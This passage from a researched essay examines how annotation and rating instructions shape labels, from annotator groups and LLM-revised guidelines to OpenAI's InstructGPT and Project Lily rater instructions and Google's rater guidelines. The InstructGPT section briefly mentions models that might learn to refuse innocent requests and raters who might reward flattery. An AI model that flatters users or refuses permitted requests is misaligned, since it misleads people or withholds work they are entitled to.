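Both groups began with a pilot and wrote questions that were too easy. The researchers asked for harder questions that needed different passages, and gave both groups clearer slides and examples of improved conversations. They also added automatic hints and a final checklist to the annotation tool. The direct group also had video meetings and a small practice round with feedback. The table gives averages per conversation.

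| | Pilot, direct | Pilot, indirect | Main phase, direct | Main phase, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 53 | 33 | 127 | 491 |
| Questions | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Edited answers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

Both groups improved, but the direct group improved much more. Much of the gap comes from the length of the direct group's conversations. The direct group edited 92% of answers, compared with 71% in the indirect group, and found about 2.3 relevant passages per question, compared with 1.7. The indirect group's figures exclude its weakest work, because the annotation company had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations.

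Members of the direct group then reviewed the conversations and accepted 110 of 127 from their own group, 173 of 251 from the indirect group, and 53 of 75 that a language model had generated. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have preferred their own group's work. They defend the reviewers by noting that 74% of the indirect group's rejected conversations had at least one automatic warning, for example about too few passages. But 60% of the accepted ones did too, so the warnings are weak evidence against favouritism.

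In February 2025, Rosenthal and colleagues surveyed all seven direct annotators and 24 of the indirect ones. The direct group took an average of 60–75 minutes to write a conversation, and the indirect group took 30–45. The researchers suggest that distance from the requester made the indirect group work faster and less carefully. But the indirect group also wrote shorter conversations. Dividing these times by the average number of questions gives roughly 8–10 minutes per question for the direct group and 7–11 for the indirect group.

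The survey gives better evidence of misunderstanding. All seven direct annotators listed the steps of the task in the right order, while some indirect annotators did not. Of the ten indirect annotators who had written more than 100 conversations, three still got the order wrong, so practice without correction had not taught it to them.

### From questions to tutorials

Slides and direct contact were enough to train the direct group. The indirect group needed fuller materials, so the researchers turned the slides into video tutorials. They received no comments on the tutorials from the indirect group and had to guess what was unclear.

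The direct group's questions helped the researchers guess what the indirect group was struggling with. Direct annotators had already raised many of the problems that appeared in the indirect group's early conversations, such as how to use the tool to find different passages for each question. The researchers used this feedback to revise the guidelines and the videos. In one of their examples, a second question returned the same three passages as the first, and its answer repeated much of the first answer. With a vaguer question, shown beside it, the annotator had to search again and edit heavily.

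Crowd workers who find ambiguities can likewise improve instructions for people who never asked about them. However, Rosenthal and colleagues did not measure how much the revised tutorials improved the indirect group's work. The method also identifies only what confuses the direct group. Seven mostly experienced annotators might not think to ask about something that puzzles a newcomer.

The survey offers little support for the researchers' suggestion that automatic hints can replace some of the feedback an indirect group lacks. When asked how much quality would suffer without the hints, on a scale from 1 to 5, the direct group gave an average of 4.29 and the indirect group 2.88.

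Rosenthal and colleagues recommend having the larger, indirect group write conversations and the direct group review them. A review took 30–45 minutes, about half the time the direct group needed to write a conversation. But reviewers could not add questions or passages. After review, the indirect group's accepted conversations averaged 3.4 edited answers, up from 2.9 but still less than half the direct group's average.

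### What else differed between the groups

Contact with the requester was only one of several differences.

| | Direct group | Indirect group |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | By the hour | Per accepted conversation |
| Annotation experience | At least five years for 5 of 7 | Up to three years for 16 of 24 |
| Age | 60 or older for 6 of 7 | Under 60 for all 24 |
| Training | Slides, meetings and an extra practice round | Slides and video tutorials |

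Pay could explain much of the gap in conversation length. If IBM paid the same for every accepted conversation, indirect annotators had no financial reason to ask more than the minimum number of questions. Their conversations grew only from 4.0 to 4.2 questions, while the direct group, who earned more by taking longer, doubled the length of theirs.

The best evidence that contact mattered comes from the pilot, in which the groups produced similar work despite their different backgrounds, so the direct group was probably not better from the start. But experience and hourly pay may matter more when a task becomes harder, because experienced annotators can make better use of feedback and hourly workers are paid for the time they spend acting on it.

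Rosenthal and colleagues say their study was not controlled and that pay may have affected quality. Their results support the combination of direct contact, hourly pay, experienced staff and extra practice, but can't show how much the contact contributed. To find out, IBM could have given a random half of the outside annotators a way to message the researchers while keeping everyone's pay the same.

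### Putting the training into the text

The direct group learned in conversation much of what the indirect group had to learn from written or recorded materials. A language model that labels data depends even more on the text, since it has no access to what was taught in a training session unless someone writes it down. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tried to write that training down.

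Human annotators usually train by labeling sample texts, comparing their labels with reference labels and learning from their mistakes. Kim and colleagues argue that if people need this training, the guidelines must be missing something, and requesters should add it.

This is only partly right. Training also gives people practice and draws their attention to rules they may have skipped, as annotators may have done with the longer text in the surgical experiment. But some of the mistakes Kim and colleagues found do depend on knowledge an outsider would lack. Their reference labels follow MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary, which abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as "DM" because "MD" already stood for muscular dystrophy. A careful reader who didn't know this would expect "MD".

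They used the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of 793 summaries of medical papers in which experts had marked 6,892 mentions of diseases. The guidelines divide the mentions into specific diseases, classes of disease, modifiers (such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families") and composite mentions, which name several diseases in one phrase. The revision process had three stages:

1. GPT-4o labelled five sample texts using the original guidelines.
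2. Software compared its labels with the reference labels and listed missed diseases, false alarms and wrong categories. If the average F1 score was below 0.8, the process continued. The researchers chose this threshold because it reflected the lowest agreement between the human annotators of the corpus.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as a moderator, wrote a report on the causes of the errors and revised the guidelines, for example by adding edge cases. In another version, a human expert analysed the errors and made the revisions with the help of the report.

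The table gives F1 scores. Except in the second row, GPT-4o had to mark exactly the right words and choose the right category.

| | No guidelines | Original guidelines | Revised by GPT-4o | Revised by a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All mentions, ignoring category | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Specific diseases | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Classes of disease | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
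| Modifiers | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Composite mentions | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Almost half of the improvement from 0.36 to 0.58 came from including the original guidelines. The human expert's revision added more than GPT-4o's, but mainly by helping the model choose categories. When scoring ignored category, GPT-4o's revision did slightly better than the expert's.

The human revision also lowered the score for composite mentions, from 0.42 with the original guidelines to 0.07. In "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes", for example, GPT-4o marked only "Pfeiffer syndromes" and labelled it a specific disease. The published figures suggest that the test had only about 20 composite mentions, so the fall may amount to finding two instead of ten. Still, a requester who fixes one rule should check every category again, because the overall score can rise while one category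 gets much worse.

Five sample texts may also contain too few examples of the rarer categories to guide a revision. Kim and colleagues don't report how many texts they used for the final scores or whether they repeated the test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow the same guidelines better. The researchers also didn't give the revised guidelines to human annotators, so the study doesn't show whether better guidelines would reduce the need to train them.

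### The risk of talking first

Discussion can improve labels as well as guidelines. *Cicero* (2018) reports that crowd workers who debated difficult items over several turns raised their accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a single exchange, though at a higher cost. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), group discussions helped people who were labelling anti-autistic language understand how their colleagues approached the task.

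The main risk is that annotators adopt the opinion of whoever is most insistent, or of the requester. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, observed a similar problem in panels of language models that judged scientific claims. When the models on a panel were alike, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Language models may not behave like human annotators, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best argument will persuade a group. Among the group methods that Carro and colleagues tested with people, weighted voting was the most accurate.

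The requester has particular influence because annotators want to keep their jobs. *SONIC-O1* (2026) describes a five-person team that discussed disagreements at weekly meetings, voted if they couldn't agree and let a research scientist break ties. In prescriptive labelling, someone has to decide what the rule means, so this can be a sensible way to settle cases. But annotators who know the scientist's views may start to anticipate them, and their agreement will then be weak evidence that the written rule is clear. An open channel such as the chat room OpenAI ran for its labellers, which the next section covers, carries the same risk.

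The two raters in the earlier example each chose correctly on 80 of 100 pairs. If they labelled separately, they would disagree on about 32 pairs. One of them would be wrong on each of those, and discussion could correct the mistake. If the second rater copied the first, they would agree on every pair, but both would be wrong on 20 and would have no disagreements to show them which ones.

### Labelling independently before discussion

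Thomson Reuters uses independent labelling to keep this information. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on the company's language model, recommend a workflow for experts whose labels will be used to check automated judges:

1. Write the guidelines and screen them for common flaws, such as ambiguous definitions.
2. Choose a varied trial batch with plenty of edge cases, and have the annotators label it independently.
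3. Discuss the disagreements as a group and update the guidelines.
4. Have annotators label the full set, then measure their agreement.
5. Return only the disputed items for discussion. If two annotators can't agree, a neutral expert chosen in advance decides.

The neutral expert prevents the decision from going to "whoever argues longer". Chen and colleagues base these recommendations on their experience and don't report a measured effect. They also value close contact. Their regular team of experts increasingly spotted problems in data collection plans and proposed new training tasks.

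Discussing only disputed items also saves time. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked 200 conversations separately, agreed fully on 186 and discussed only the other 14. However, both had started from the same suggested labels, which may have anchored them. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) describes a stricter procedure in which two experts saw neither each other's decisions nor the automated judge's until they had finished.

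Annotators sometimes need a better rule before they can settle a dispute. The experts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) set unresolved cases aside until they had developed the guidelines further. But they did not update labels they had already agreed on, so some of those labels could conflict with the final rules.

A team can also reach a shared understanding in discussion and forget to write it down. To check for this, the requester can give the finished guidelines to people who took no part in the discussion. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, two annotators labelled trial batches separately and used their disagreements to refine the guidelines. Two additional annotators then labelled 30 items with the final version. Their agreement was 0.90 and 0.78 on the two scores, so the guidelines seem to have worked for people who hadn't helped refine them.

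Independent labelling doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains why a majority vote can make it worse. If a misleading rule leaves each annotator with a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right about 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352). The annotators may also agree on many of the wrong labels, which would never come up for discussion.

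Not every disagreement needs to end in consensus. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) distinguishes unclear rules from "reasonable pluralism", where experts understand the task but differ deeply. It describes asking a larger group of experts to decide such cases. In descriptive labelling, the requester doesn't need a decision, and discussion mainly helps to find out whether someone misread the question.

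## Instructions for people who rate chatbot answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI's researchers used raters' choices to train models to summarise text. The raters liked the summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Raters had tended to favour summaries that copied from the original.

An early version of the project had also asked for scores from 1 to 10. The researchers found it hard to judge a rater's work from these scores, because two good raters could use the scale differently. Scores also drifted as raters got used to the model's changing output. In its next project, OpenAI put much more effort into getting raters and researchers to apply the same standard.

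### Training raters to judge summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers made many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New raters took paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

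The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly from most to least important: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers gave no fixed method for weighing them against each other, and told raters that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback". Someone with only the document would therefore have lacked part of the standard.

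Some rules were much firmer for a separate task, in which raters scored summaries from 1 to 7. A summary with even a small claim that wasn't in the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. The instructions also included answers to questions from the first small group of raters.

Raters comparing summaries had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post. Someone who already knows the story can easily overlook a confusing sentence, so this order helped raters notice problems they might have missed with only a rule about clarity.

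While working, raters could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasional video calls. About 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the raters. The table gives the agreement rates.

| Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Raters with researchers, on a subset of comparisons | 77% |
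| Researchers with one another, on the same subset | 73% |
| Raters with researchers, estimated for the reward model's training data | 73% |
| Raters with one another, on the training data | 72% |
| Researchers with one another, after discussing the comparisons | about 95% |

Much of the remaining disagreement probably didn't come from raters misunderstanding the instructions, since raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers had no settled answer to many comparisons until they discussed them, and the 95% figure may partly reflect people deferring to colleagues.

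Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether raters' standards drifted by regularly having them compare one model's summaries with human-written ones. The share of choices favouring the model stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the raters' standards did too. But the researchers had changed how they selected, trained and kept in contact with raters all at once, so we can't tell from the results which change helped.

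The trained models wrote longer summaries than people had. Adjusting for length lowered the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Conciseness was fifth on the list of qualities, which may have encouraged raters to accept longer summaries, though a longer summary can also hold more of the essence.

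### Choosing raters for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters had to judge answers to almost anything a customer might type, including requests on sensitive topics. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive content, such as toxic or political text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
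3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally choose contractors by their demographic characteristics.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement in each of the first two tests and an average score of 6 in the third, but made the final choice subjectively.

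They also hired a second group of raters without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for agreement. It may still have been useful, because it was meant to find people who would notice harmful content, and a careful rater can disagree with colleagues who miss it.

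### Helpful, truthful and harmless

For the final evaluations, OpenAI gave raters definitions of "helpful," "truthful," and "harmless," along with a list of examples. The table has shortened versions. Coyne objects that the three words leave raters to guess whose standards apply, but this criticism concerns only the headline of OpenAI's instructions.

| Word | Definition | Examples of good behaviour |
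|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answers the question the user meant to ask; doesn't assume that "football" means American football |
| Truthful | Gives accurate information and doesn't mislead | Corrects a false assumption when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail |
| Harmless | Causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions | Gives no bad real-world advice; writes violent content only if the user asks for it |

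The examples settle some cases that the words alone leave unclear. Without them, a rater might reward a cautious reply that it's "not totally clear" why Clinton went to jail, although she never did. But the definitions don't fully answer Coyne's objection, because raters still had to decide whose idea of bad advice or biased language to use.

Earlier in the project, raters also had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it made raters speculate about how people would use the text. An insulting paragraph could be harmful in a customer service chat but useful for training a toxicity detector. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained sexual content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters could answer most of these from the text itself.

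### A change of priorities

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and OpenAI changed their order of priority during the project. Raters had to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note to get out of work. One answer is a convincing note, and the other is a refusal with a suggestion to ask for a day off. A rater who correctly applies the training priorities should choose the note, while one who correctly applies the evaluation priorities should choose the refusal.

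Because the reward model learned only from choices made for training, it would tend to favour the fake note. OpenAI then measured the finished chatbot by the other standard. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training for them would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. Different applications carry different risks, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

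In the evaluations, raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the change of standard didn't prevent a large improvement. Presumably most of the customers' requests involved no such conflict. But anyone who combined the two sets of ratings without recording which priorities applied to each would have had contradictory labels for some of the most important cases.

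### One question for borderline cases

Even in the evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness didn't always take priority over helpfulness. Raters could favour an answer that was much more helpful but only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters had to choose the one less likely to harm the user. They could mark a tie if this was unclear.

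When a choice was still close, OpenAI told raters to imagine the task was their own and ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

For example, a user asks how to reset a router without naming the model. One answer asks which model it is, and the other gives instructions for the three most common ones. OpenAI's list of helpful behaviour included asking for clarification when a request is too confusing, but also avoiding long answers and working out what the user means. Detailed rules would have to cover how confusing a request must be, how many alternatives an answer may list and what to do if the user seems to be in a hurry. A rater who imagines being the user can weigh all of this at once.

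The question works because most people already expect a good assistant to be polite and competent and not to pretend to know things, so OpenAI didn't have to write a rule for each expectation. *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a commentary on working conditions for people who label data, contrasts rule-based instructions with standard-based ones. The limit of 5 for a summary with an unsupported claim is a rule, because raters can check whether it applies. The customer assistant question is a standard, which leaves more to the rater's judgment.

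The disadvantage of the question is that "you" refers to the rater, not the user. Of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States, the Philippines or Bangladesh. An older user in another country might expect a different kind of service. Raters may also enjoy flattery, so the question could lead them to reward it. Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare raters who had the question with raters who didn't, so they couldn't measure how much it helped.

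### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed a more recent OpenAI rating project. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT and rate possible answers. He bases his account on leaked instruction guides, messages and prompts, and on unnamed workers. 404 Media did not publish the prompts, to protect its sources.

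Contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, they rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

The summary addresses a problem Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022, that raters might misunderstand what the user meant because they didn't write the prompts. If one Project Lily contractor thinks a user wants sympathy and another thinks they want legal advice, their summaries would show why they gave different scores. Contractors sometimes also see a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, which can help them work out what the user wants but makes the review more intrusive.

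One guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The guides also discourage flattery and claims of human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say "I found some information", for example, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Contractors mark answers down for too many emojis, a patronising tone and phrases typical of AI writing. They flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise check accuracy.

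These rules can be hard to apply together. If a user writes that their father has died, "I know what that's like" is warm but claims an experience that ChatGPT hasn't had. "I'm so sorry" makes no such claim, but a strict rater might object that a chatbot can't feel sorry. A requester could settle this by giving raters one acceptable example and one unacceptable one. Cox's report doesn't show whether OpenAI's guides cover this case.

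According to Tom's Hardware, one anonymous reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, but the report gives no example of a contradiction. The same reviewer described the work as "very rote", though it reportedly paid over $50 an hour.

The complaint is plausible, because OpenAI's published instructions from 2022 also contain a contradiction. In a test of whether models could continue a sentence without being toxic, raters scored how naturally the text continued. The introduction gave a scale from 0 to 2, but the definition of the score used a scale from 1 to 7. A later paragraph used 2 as the score for a plausible continuation, but a 2 would be very poor on the scale from 1 to 7. OpenAI probably changed the scale and missed two references to the old one.

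Ouyang and colleagues say that they changed their instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure, and that they corrected confusing or inconsistent passages. Frequent changes can therefore mean that a requester is listening to raters. They become a problem if nobody records which version raters used for each rating. The leaked material, as reported, doesn't make clear whether OpenAI keeps such records.

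OpenAI told 404 Media that it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information from conversations before contractors see them, but the company acknowledges that the filter can miss some. OpenAI did not directly answer whether it had told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website saying that people may review content to "improve model performance". These replies don't address the reviewer's complaint about the guidelines.

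### Google's public guidelines

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, says Google has about 16,000 search raters, whose scores help to test and train its ranking system. Raters often compare two sets of search results, one from the current system and one from a version Google is testing. Google says the scores don't directly affect where a page appears.

Google's guidelines for search quality raters are public. They shrank from 175 pages in 2020 to 167 in July 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). The September 2025 edition has 182 pages, which TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* treats as the current length.

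Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) has a separate section on the role of examples, before the rules for rating pages. Keeping rules and examples distinct makes the document easier to revise. In November 2023, Google (2023) simplified the definitions for "Needs Met", a scale for how well a result serves the person searching, and replaced outdated and redundant examples with modern ones, such as short videos. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), the 2025 edition mostly added examples and minor clarifications.

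A separate Google page for website owners illustrates how rules and examples work together. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* quotes the page's descriptions of four qualities that raters learn to assess. One is effort, meaning how much human work went into a page or the system behind it. Translating a poem by hand takes high effort, while generating large amounts of text with AI and not checking it takes little or none. Another is skill, though Google gives the example of someone sharing a new way to clear snow from a driveway, who generally doesn't need specialised expertise.

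Even guidelines this long leave a lot to raters' judgement. In March 2023, they included the phrase "use your judgment" 19 times, or roughly once every nine pages. For instance, they told raters to use their judgement when the criteria didn't cover a case. The long rulebook and OpenAI's one-sentence question are therefore more alike than they look, because both rely on raters' judgement where no specific rule applies.

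OpenAI's and Google's instructions differ on whose judgement raters should use. OpenAI asked raters which answer "you" would rather receive. Google asks them to think of other people in the area they rate for, in a heading that reads "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale". Google's approach answers Coyne's question more clearly, but a rater may not know what those people want.

None of these accounts of Google's guidelines gives an agreement rate, so they can't show whether 182 pages produce better ratings than OpenAI's much shorter instructions. The two companies' raters also do different tasks. A search rater may spend years applying the same scales, so a long document is more worthwhile than it would be for a project lasting a few weeks.

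### Deadlines and unpaid reading

Raters can't follow instructions they don't have time to read. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* describes its writer's experience with AI rating jobs for outside companies. The writer found the time allowed for tasks too short to do them carefully, and never learned which company's AI product the work was for.

Reading two answers as long as the 356-word necklace answer takes about three minutes at 240 words a minute, and reading nine takes about 13. Reading the prompt, checking facts and looking up a rule take more time. A rater with only five minutes to rank nine such answers would have to skim them and, even with better definitions of "truthful", would probably rely on features visible at a glance, such as length and formatting.

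Time spent on instructions may also be unpaid. A writer for The Spinoff who spent 18 months training AI systems describes being in another unpaid training session late one night and unable to face the instructions. Reading a 182-page guide once, at two minutes a page, takes about six hours. Raters who aren't paid for those hours have a reason to skim. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, paid raters for their training.

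Vague instructions are another common complaint. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that assignments often begin with ambiguous instructions, and that employers, to protect trade secrets, don't tell workers who the client is or what the labels are for. This makes gaps in the instructions harder to fill. For example, a rater can guess how to treat a violent joke if they know the answer is for a children's homework helper.

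These accounts don't show how common the problems are. People with bad experiences may be more likely to write about them, and conditions vary widely. In OpenAI's 2022 survey, raters generally enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the researchers' help. But only 19 people answered, and their employer ran the survey.

### Rating the same answers in two ways

Raters can disagree about chatbot answers because of the answers, the raters or the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes by having people label the same data twice. They took 720 prompts, each with two possible answers, from a preference dataset that Anthropic released. Half came from the helpfulness part of the dataset and half from the harmlessness part.

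The annotators were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. They had an hour of interactive training, but Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept the instructions general, asking about the "quality" of an answer without defining the term so that annotators could interpret it in their own way.

In one task, annotators scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two answers together and either chose the better one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. The same annotators did both tasks with the same answers, at different times and in a different order. Two annotators labelled each item.

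| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both annotators had the same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Large disagreements | 9.8% | 13% |

When annotators scored answers separately, the researchers treated the answer each annotator scored higher as the one that annotator preferred. They defined a large disagreement as a difference of at least three points, on a scale from 1 to 5 for separate scores and from −2 to 2 for comparisons.

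Dsouza and Kovatchev found that annotators agreed about as much when scoring single answers as when comparing two. They found no evidence for the assumption, common among developers, that comparisons are more reliable. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's experience in 2019, because OpenAI's problem came partly from scores drifting as the model changed, while Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators judged a fixed set of answers.

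Individual annotators' scores and direct choices showed the same preference only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases, the two favoured opposite answers, and in the rest the annotator had a preference in only one task. The items that caused large disagreements also differed between tasks, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of the task, and that disagreement depends more on how the requester sets up the task than on the items.

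That conclusion is probably too strong. Nobody did the same task twice, so the study can't show how much annotators' ratings would have changed anyway. In the earlier study of "annoying" passages in research papers, two annotators changed 16–24% of their labels even though the task stayed the same. With only two annotators per item, a single careless click could also make an easy item look ambiguous. A third group that scored the answers separately both times would have shown how much of the change came from the task.

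The study also varied the form of the question but kept the instructions the same. It didn't define quality for any of the annotators, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's definitions or priorities would have reduced the disagreement. An annotator might think mainly about accuracy when scoring one answer but notice tone when comparing two. Telling annotators which matters more could make the scores and comparisons more consistent with each other.

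Combining the labels from both tasks barely improved agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 for the combined data and 0.44 for the comparisons alone. On the items with large disagreements, even four labels gave no clear answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that combining labels on these items would have much the same effect as discarding them, but discarding them could remove the conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness that raters most need instructions for.

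Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the data. The models agreed with one another more than people did, which the researchers think may reflect bias and a lack of diversity. The models' choices of the better answer correlated moderately with people's, but the models agreed poorly with people on how much better it was. Replacing raters with models could therefore raise agreement while changing what the labels measure.
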